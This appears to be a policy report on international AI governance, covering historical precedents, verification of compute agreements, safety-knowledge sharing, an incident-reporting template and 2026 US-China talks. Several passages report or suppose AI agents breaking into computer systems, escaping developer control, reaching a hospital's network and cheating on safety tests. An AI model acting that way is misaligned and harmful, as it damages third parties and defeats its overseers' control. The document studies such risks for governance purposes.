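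Soon after signing, the Soviet government began greatly expanding its programme under the cover of Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made civilian medicines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States had strong suspicions, but the West learned the scale of the programme only when one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

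A major breach went on for about 15 years before outsiders had good evidence of it. The United States didn't resume its own programme in response, which is some comfort. Most other members are probably keeping their word, but it is hard to be sure without inspections.

Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but their draft failed in 2001 when the United States rejected it. The United States argued that inspections would miss cheating while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, and AI inspections would face it too. The convention is the strongest historical argument against an AI agreement that consists only of promises.

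### Power companies that inspect each other

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody, but the American power companies that owned reactors realised that another could put them all out of business. That December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police their own plants. It is the closest precedent for AI developers who want to check each other's safety.

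INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, spends around two weeks watching crews work and questioning managers. INPO then grades the plant, and chief executives hear in front of their peers how their plants compare. Ho Nieh, chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that these reviews are far more intrusive than the government's own.

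Peer pressure alone would probably have been too weak. INPO, which had better information than the regulator, had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. The regulator had the power to close the plant, and did so in 1987 after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owners a scathing assessment, which helped to force out the company's top executives.

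Insurance gave the reviews more force. Reddy, in a blog post on AI liability, explains how this works in the United States under the Price-Anderson Act. Reactor owners must buy the most private insurance they can get, from a pool of insurers with good reason to watch them. If a major accident costs more than that insurance covers, every owner in the country owes a further payment, now more than $150 million per reactor, so each company can lose money through a rival's carelessness. Insurers also use INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

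The reviews seem to benefit the plants themselves. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. Regulation and equipment also improved over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the safety record is due to INPO.

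After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War applied the idea worldwide by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Its reviews are confidential, which makes plants more willing to admit mistakes but also keeps the public from learning which plants did badly. The company that ran Fukushima was a member, but this did not prevent the meltdowns there in 2011. WANO then made its reviews broader and more frequent.

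AI developers, like nuclear reactor owners, fear that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them, but they compete more directly. When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began, most American power companies were monopolies in their own territories, so a company could teach another to run its reactor better without losing customers. AI companies sell to the same customers, and a method for making a model reliable is also a selling point.

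INPO now faces a version of this problem. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs, many of them startups, has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another hopes to join soon, and a third says it is too early to commit. Scott Morris, a former official of the regulator, thinks newcomers see INPO as red tape because they haven't yet experienced the savings. Younger AI companies might react the same way to a similar body, unless insurers or customers insisted that they join.

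Nuclear operators also had time to develop today's safety systems, which *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) notes took decades and a good deal of trial and error.

### Grading governments instead of companies

In aviation, shipping and finance, international bodies set standards and governments apply them to their own companies. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a Foreign Affairs article, points out that these bodies assess whether governments regulate companies properly and do not inspect the companies themselves. They rely on other countries and on markets to act on the findings.

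The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) grew out of a 1944 conference in Chicago. In 2015 it publicly flagged Thailand for failing to fix serious gaps in how it licensed airlines. ICAO imposed no penalties itself, but Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which kept Thai airlines from opening American routes. The Thai government overhauled its aviation regulator, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

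American aviation standards also spread without compulsion. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article on trust in AI, foreign airlines adopted them because insurers and partners demanded it. The article also praises the American system for reporting near misses, which protects the people who report. NASA runs the system and removes names before the regulator sees the reports. AI developers would need similar protection before volunteering their own near misses.

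The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets the rules for shipping, but each ship follows the law of the country where its owner registers it, and some countries attract owners by being lax. Since 1982, European port authorities have jointly inspected foreign ships that call at their harbours. They can hold unsafe ships in port. They also publish white, grey and black lists of the countries that register ships, and they inspect ships from countries with poor records more often. An AI company that moved to a lenient country could face similar checks when it tried to sell to customers elsewhere.

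The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, has probably gone furthest. The G7 countries created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. Its members evaluate each other's laws and supervision. Countries with serious gaps go on a grey list while they fix them, and the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a black list.

Most of the pressure on listed countries then comes from banks. FATF asks its members to have their banks make extra checks on business with black-listed countries. A bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to handle dollar payments, so many banks find it simpler to stop doing business with listed countries. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the flow of capital into a country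 by 7.6% of its national income on average. FATF's membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

FATF is better at changing laws than at stopping crime. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. FATF is also more lenient with powerful countries. Its 2016 evaluation found the United States non-compliant on identifying who really owns companies, yet FATF never put the country on its grey list. A December 2026 evaluation called the American system "mature and highly capable" but still found "longstanding gaps" in corporate transparency (Jarvis 2026, *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says*). FATF did suspend Russia's membership in 2023, though its members have not agreed to blacklist it.

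### Trager's proposal for AI

Shlomit Wagman, who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. States developed nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, whereas private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Banks, like AI companies, compete fiercely and face dangers that none of them can contain alone.

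Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, has worked on a similar idea for several years. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Trager's Foreign Affairs article, published on 3 December 2026, adapts this proposal into a standards body on the FATF model. He sees little chance for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI, but thinks the standards body could exist within months because a summit declaration would be enough to create it.

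Its members would agree on public safety standards and write them into national law. They might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept outside evaluations. They could also allow AI to develop the next generation of AI only under strict supervision, and only where people can stop the process. The body would check each country's laws, which is easy because laws are public. It would also collect data from the cloud companies that rent out computing power. These companies would have a role like that of banks in FATF's system.

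Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. They could refuse to import AI services from badly regulated places and to export what developers there need. The Netherlands could hold back its chipmaking machines, Germany its optics, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan their chipmaking materials. Countries that complied would get better access to models and computing power. Trager would give the United States and China permanent seats but no exemption from the rules. He thinks the body would be worth creating even if neither joined at first.

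Much of the plan's appeal is that it requires little of rivals. Nobody has to let foreign inspectors into a data centre. A country that stays out loses markets and supplies, and in theory it would lose more with each new member. This reverses the usual problem Barrett describes, in which outsiders do better than signatories.

The threat of cutting off chips is least convincing against the countries that matter most. FATF's lists work largely because banks need dollars and the United States actively polices access to them. If the United States fell short on AI safety, the penalty would have to come from countries like Taiwan, whose largest chipmaker gets about 70% of its revenue from North American customers. Cutting those customers off would badly hurt Taiwan's economy and perhaps its security. The threat would work well against a middle-sized country with few chips of its own, but such a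 country is unlikely to be building the most dangerous system.

Checking a country's laws also does not establish that its models are safe. A Council on Foreign Relations article on American AI regulation says there is no settled science for assessing frontier systems, and that a one-time certificate fails for a system that keeps changing. A country could require every test in the standard and still miss the danger. FATF has a similar weakness, but money launderers cause harm gradually. Trager accepts that the body he proposes could not match nuclear inspections or stop a secret government programme without tracking chips and visiting sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes the inspections he leaves out, with inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres. That would catch more, but getting two rivals to accept it would be far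 harder.

The world may also end up with more than one such body. *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a commentary in the Argentine outlet Perfil, describes the AI cooperation organisation that China announced in 2026 with 38 countries, mainly to help developing countries adopt the technology. It also notes that an earlier partnership, though open to all, made new members endorse principles they had no part in writing. If China and its partners had the same objection to Trager's standards, companies might face two sets of certificates, and each bloc could keep trading within itself.

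Even so, the plan could start small and cost little, and the cloud companies' reports would give governments information they don't have now. A Brookings commentary that also cites FATF urges the G7 to accept the AI industry's offer of common standards but make them enforceable. Either version would do more to raise the lowest standards than to slow the leaders.

### Famous cases and visible disasters

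People who argue for AI agreements tend to cite past successes. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, whose plan for middle powers would make market access depend on safety, cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy, according to PYMNTS. The last two have a mixed record. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement only in 2025, five years after Covid-19 spread around the world, and postponed the hardest part, the rules for sharing virus samples and the vaccines made from them.

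The cases in this section are not a random sample. The Montreal Protocol is famous because it worked, and it may have worked because the ozone problem was unusually easy. Agreements that governments never signed leave little trace, so a list of precedents makes cooperation look more likely than it is. A condition found in several successes, such as a small number of producers, may also have been present in failed attempts that are now forgotten.

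Disaster, or at least a frightening discovery, came first in many of them:

| What happened | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* sinks, April 1912 | First convention on safety at sea, January 1914 | 21 months |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979 | 9 months |
| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | WANO, May 1989 | 3 years |
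| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | FATF rules on terrorist financing, October 2001 | 7 weeks |

ICAO and the original FATF are exceptions. The quickest responses came from organisations that already existed or companies that already knew each other. This is a reason to set up an AI body early, even a weak one, so that it can adopt stricter rules in the weeks after an accident. The pattern is more worrying for the most serious AI risks. Air safety improved because investigators could learn from each crash while airlines kept flying. After a severe enough loss of control over AI, there might be no chance to write better rules.

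The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may already have been AI's warning. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, quotes a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency who called it the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm, a student's experiment that went wrong in 1988 and infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet. Within weeks of the worm, the US government had funded a team to coordinate responses to such attacks, and other countries later copied it. Trager adds that Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Tencent have all found their own agents breaking into computer systems, which makes it harder for Beijing to regard runaway agents as an American problem.

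## Which AI safety work rivals could share without losing an advantage

AI safety work often improves the system it protects, whereas a lock on a nuclear warhead does not make the warhead more powerful. A government that shares AI safety work may therefore be strengthening a rival.

### How safety work leaks advantage

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly. This made models less likely to give harmful answers, but also much better at following instructions, which is most of what customers pay for. The method works for whatever the raters like. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that they could reward agreement with Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom and equality.

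Sharing safety tests can also give rivals an advantage. A developer can train a model on the hacking exercises and scoring system used to test whether models can break into computer networks. Testers also have to draw out a model's best performance to learn the worst it could do, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their models. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers now include the phrase in the standing instructions of their reasoning models. Tests for weapons knowledge carry a further risk because they need an answer key, which a weapon-maker would want.

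Scientists study how models work internally largely to find out whether they are safe, but even this research has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. RAND notes that these designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of chips, including Chinese companies under American export controls.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, suggests that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. This rule of thumb is sensible but hard to apply because there is no common scale for safety. A technique that cuts harmful answers by a quarter may do nothing to stop a model from escaping its developer's control. If American developers already use the technique, sharing it would also give the 2% capability gain only to their Chinese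 competitors.

### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues consider four areas of technical cooperation: research on verification, written protocols, shared infrastructure such as computers and testing software, and evaluations of models. In each, they ask whether cooperation could advance the most capable AI anywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give somebody an opening for sabotage. Their reasoning comes down to this:

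| Area | Advances the frontier? | Helps a rival more? | Exposes secrets? | Opens the way to sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Rarely. Proving how much computing a training run used does not improve the model | Avoidable, if checks cover only what all parties already know | Possibly. Inspectors counting chips may see a site's security systems | Yes. A hidden backdoor could let its owner fake compliance |
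| Protocols | No. They write down existing knowledge | Very little, for the same reason | Not on ordinary topics | Not directly, though a state can steer a standard to suit its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Possibly. Software for safety experiments can speed up other research | Possibly, though partners may notice what a rival does on a shared system | Sometimes, if it builds on national systems | Yes. A partner could misuse shared computers or tamper with them |
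| Evaluations | Indirectly. Developers may treat a hard test as a target | Yes, if testers share ways of drawing out a model's best performance | Yes for cyberattack skills, no for biased answers | Yes, if joint testing gives a partner access to the models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. The main danger with protocols is political. World Trade Organization rules push countries to use international standards instead of their own, and Chinese companies have promoted standards that favour them and then apply to foreign firms in China. The researchers regard this as an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

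These ratings are expert judgements, and another group of experts could weigh the same arguments differently. Nobody has measured how much capability leaked out of a joint safety project. The areas are also broad, so a government would do better to judge each project than to rely on its area's rating. Britain's testing software, Inspect, counts as infrastructure and carries little risk, while some verification research could uncover properties of a model that its own developer didn't know about. The paper also leaves out the benefits, so an area can be rated safe because work in it achieves little.

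Researchers share a good deal of work whatever governments decide. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China published deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI. That was ordinary commercial research, and it probably gave away more capability than a joint paper on incident reporting could.

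### How far to go

RAND's commentary, published in January 2025, was more cautious. It recommended that the United States keep talking to Chinese experts, since cooperation on nuclear locks had depended on earlier contact. It favored avoiding technical work, as the safer course, and instead discussing risk management procedures, red lines, incident reporting and the running of a safety institute. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form.

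RAND agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols. They disagree mostly about verification research, which is technical work that Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can do together.

RAND is cautious about sharing safety techniques, although it accepts that China's researchers will discover most of them anyway. It argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. But if progress speeds up, a rival that learns a safety method a few months late may spend those months running its most powerful systems without it.

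Sheehan would go further and have the two countries share approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Where the details are too sensitive, experts could discuss the general approach. He also expects that some of the next advances may come from China. Without any contact, he argues, each government will assume that the other is neglecting safety. Technical experts can often tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, without having to believe the other side's promises.

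Sheehan opposes bargaining over safety work. If China offered it in exchange for chips, he would refuse, because a government that acts on safety only as a concession will do it badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise recommends frequent meetings between technical experts in government, with neither side making concessions in return for the other's cooperation.

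The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes a more ambitious argument: time is the scarcest resource for keeping AI under control, and the United States and China could gain some by easing the pressure to move fast. Sharing tests would not be enough to ease that pressure. An agreement to slow down would, but each government would want to verify that the other was complying.

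### What checking an agreement would take

Suppose the two countries agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Each would declare its large data centres, and the other would compare the list with satellite images, power supply records and intelligence reports. Inspectors would count the chips using each chip's unique identifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests cross-checking the count against electricity use. If a site declares 10,000 chips that should draw 10 megawatts and the meter shows 13, the declaration may be missing about 3,000 chips.

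A developer could prove what its chips are doing, which a chip count doesn't show, by keeping a log of each training run. The log would include the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model, and the developer would hand over a short digital fingerprint of every entry. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the entry, but it would no longer match if the developer later changed the entry. Inspectors would pick entries at random and rerun those parts of the training on computers that both sides trusted. If 1% of the entries were false, rerunning 100 would give a 63% chance of finding at least one false entry, and rerunning 300 would give a 95% chance.

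The developer could also leave a forbidden run out of the log. Inspectors would therefore need devices that record the traffic between chips, or power readings precise enough to show that the logged work accounts for everything the chips did. Seals, cameras and tamper-resistant casings would have to protect these devices between visits.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reduces verification to four questions: whether the declared computing work happened as described, whether the declared models pass the required tests, whether all the computing in known data centres is accounted for, and whether there are any hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so if inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation on three of these and 30% on the last, their overall chance of catching a cheat is about 30%.

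Using several methods on each question raises the chance of detection. Baker and colleagues describe six: security features inside chips, devices on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Three independent methods with a 30% chance of detection each would together have a 66% chance, about twice what Gan's example required. Real methods are not fully independent, though, since a state that can hide a building will also choose its staff carefully.

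The plan applies only to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, so it does not cover small models or discoveries that need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research itself, including some aimed at secret projects, but ranks them only by informal assessment.

### What works now and what is still research

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimated which kinds of agreement states could verify in 2025 and which they could verify after five years of serious work:

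| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies in computer systems and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate work in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspections as currently deployable, though they need many staff and cannot watch a site continuously. It says the most demanding audits, which add surprise visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Whistleblower programmes could also start soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

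Export controls may provide the first practical trial of verification methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video tours of data centres, in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established, and argues that such checks would give governments practice for later AI agreements. The United States already has a reason to want these checks, since it needs to know where its restricted chips end up.

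Devices that monitor chips from outside are at the pilot stage. Harack and colleagues thought a focused effort might design, build and install them within months, but that new features inside chips would take years to reach enough data centres. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026) describes the company's own pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips, which checks computations by rerunning them. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including failures. A rack holds a few dozen chips, but an agreement on frontier training would have to cover hundreds of thousands.

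*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, concluded that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The most important gap may be the lack of a reliable test of the model itself. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty had a sensor that could identify banned missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no equivalent, because methods for looking inside a model don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Without such a test, two governments could prove exactly how a model was trained and still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

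### Inspecting without stealing

The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is severe in AI, because an inspector who can check a training run could also copy the model or read customers' private data. A company would worry about which competitor might get its secrets, and Gan's price of monitoring leaves out this risk.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The developer would supply encrypted records, the other side would supply secret tests, and only the results would come out. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 tests could leak no more than 1,000 bits of a model whose weights run to trillions of bits. A single answer could still be damaging, for example if it revealed whether the air force uses the model. Both sides would therefore need to agree on what kinds of question to allow, while keeping the actual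 questions secret so that the developer couldn't train the model to pass.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes leaving the chips untouched and recording the data that passes between a whole cluster and the outside world. Others would have to work out from this raw evidence whether the cluster's activity was allowed.

Security features inside the chips could in principle reveal the most. But nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust Huawei. Simpler devices outside the chips could be made in older factories that both sides could watch. Some proposals would also let inspectors switch chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would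 give an international council this power when it could not confirm compliance. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such mechanisms and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them. Even with that safeguard, a government that runs hospitals or air defences on those chips would probably refuse to accept a shutdown mechanism.

### A common incident form

Rivals reveal much less by sharing an incident report than by allowing an inspection. Suppose an AI agent escapes during a test at a company in one of two rival countries and breaks into networks in both, including a hospital's. The two governments have already agreed on a form for reporting such incidents.

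In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts, without accusations or intelligence. Both work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, and a separate IAPS memo recommends a standard written template. Written messages have practical advantages over telephone calls. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a mid-air collision in 2001. Calls on the two countries' defence line need 48 hours' notice.

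A form that followed Karson and Koh's rule might divide the information like this:

| Part of the form | Country where the agent escaped discloses | Country where it did damage discloses | Either can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the developer lost control, and whether it has regained it | When the break-ins began, and whether they continue | How officials found out |
| The system | What the agent can do, and whether copies are running elsewhere | What the agent did on the networks it entered | Model weights, code and training methods |
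| How to recognise it | Internet addresses and accounts it uses | Addresses and files it left behind | Details of software flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Harm | What damage the developer thinks possible | Which services have failed | Names of victims and patients' records |
| Response | How to block the agent or shut it down | What it has tried, and what help it needs | Military and intelligence measures |
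| Follow-up | A technical contact and the time of the next update | The same | Opinions about who is to blame |

Most of what the first country discloses would eventually appear in the victims' own computer logs, so the country gives up little by sending it early. Software flaws are the hardest entry to share, because describing the flaw that let the agent in would help the other government repair its hospitals but would also let that government break into computers elsewhere. The first country could tell the software's maker at once and put only the agent's addresses on the form until a fix was ready.

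The governments would also have to agree on when to send it. Karson and Koh limit the channel to sudden events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects a lower threshold, under which an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably be enough. In the example, Triolo's threshold would require a report at the first break-in, while Karson and Koh's might not until the hospital was in danger. The lower threshold would give more warning but produce many reports about trivial intrusions. Triolo adds that both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report to them.

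A false report could lead a rival's engineers to search for an agent that doesn't exist or shut down a working service, so the recipient should check each report against its own logs before acting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that tamper-resistant monitoring in data centres could eventually provide proof of what happened in a particular incident, such as a model's attempt to cheat on a safety test. Until then, a government could still hide an incident by not reporting it. Karson and Koh want regular exchanges in quiet periods to keep the channel working, and these could include a signed statement that there was nothing to report. If evidence of an incident turned up later, the other government would have a signed record of the false statement.

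## What governments have done together on AI safety

Governments began meeting about the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. They have since issued declarations and scientific reports and done some joint testing, but they have made no agreement that limits what a developer may build. The United States and China held one round of official talks on AI risk in 2024 and set up a regular dialogue only in September 2026.

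### Summits, testers and scientists

| Summit | What came out of it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; plan for a scientific report | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement; plan to link national safety institutes; safety promises from 16 companies | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, with little on catastrophic risk | Refused | Signed |
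| Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary declaration, mostly on spreading the benefits of AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Only two of the four texts have the backing of both the United States and China, and neither is binding. The summits' focus has also shifted, from the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi. Officials and scientists working between the summits produced more useful results.

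Nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In the first joint exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's openly available models and found that small differences in set-up could change the scores. The second exercise, which covered ten languages, found that safeguards tended to be a little weaker in other languages than in English, and that people had to check the grades AI models gave the answers. A third exercise extended the work to AI agents. These findings are modest, but an agreement to hold back any model above a certain test score would depend on them, because two governments using different settings could score the same model differently and accuse each other of cheating.

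China does not belong to the network, but it formed its own counterpart to the institutes in 2025. The British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names that year, and in December the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, came out of the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contribute to it, summarising the evidence and leaving policy recommendations to governments. The two full editions, of January 2025 and February 2026, give officials from different countries a common account of the risks. They cannot show where the danger point is, however, and cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments depended on knowing that.

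In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel that has since reported on loss of control. It also created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, while China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI.

Scientists have gone further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produced the Beijing red lines and the Venice statement, met again in Shanghai in July 2025. The participants include well-known researchers from China and the West, but they sign as individuals, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted the red lines. The meetings may matter less for their statements than for the working relationships they create, which are central to Ding's argument.

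### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. According to a 2024 article in Lawfare, Biden told Xi that they had to understand each other without "misconceptions or miscommunications".

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks went badly. Four people who attended described them to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

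In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific agreement the two countries have made about AI. It has no inspections and, like the Helsinki Protocol's targets for sulphur, probably didn't require the parties to change their plans. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, advised the incoming Trump administration to keep the dialogue going, but the administration showed little interest.

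In the spring of 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had revived the idea of an emergency channel. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) lists misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a shared concern. They did not formalise anything, however, and one specialist in *Forum*, a discussion of the summit by Stanford's DigiChina, called it almost unfruitful on science and technology.

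According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he did not think the talks would happen if China were ahead. He also said the United States would write its own best practices and values into the result and then "roll those out to the world". His reasoning implies that American interest in talks would fade as China caught up, which is when the models of AI races predict the most danger.

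Asia Times (2026) reports that many Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the AI race, and that they expected tighter controls on Chinese AI to follow.

### Two versions of the September agreement

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. Xi then made a three-day state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

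The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published the Chinese version in English in *Urgent* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI, which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
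| Dialogue | Established, to exchange views on risks and benefits | Agreed, for the same purpose |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | The two countries "agreed to establish" one | The same |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The texts contain little and agree on nearly everything. They differ on the name mostly because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the name, said it "respects the US side's wording" but did not confirm that Xi had agreed to use it. The American wording could still cause trouble, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability. An official who read the American text that way might think the channel excludes the agents already breaking into computers.

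The White House wrote that the countries had established the dialogue but had only agreed to establish the incident channel. Neither text sets a date for opening the channel.

The two governments also differ on the dialogue's role in global AI governance. A reporter pointed out to the Chinese foreign ministry that Beijing had long wanted broad, multilateral rules, while the new arrangement looked more like Washington's narrower idea of safety warnings between particular countries. According to Sputnik, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the main channel. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he also called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone.

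China has made similar arrangements with American allies. In November it agreed to set up an AI dialogue with Australia (UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*). It also issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting international governance of military AI with a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

### Shenzhen

Bessent set out American aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be the first shared safety good in the talks beyond conversation. In Bucknall and colleagues' scheme, it could count as a protocol or a riskier evaluation, depending on how much detail the testers give.

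Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

These are two different rules. The first, taken literally, would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, a weapon navies have used for decades. The second would not cover small autonomous attacks. Centrum.cz's Czech report on the meeting, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether one approval for a whole operation counts as human involvement or whether a commander must confirm each strike.

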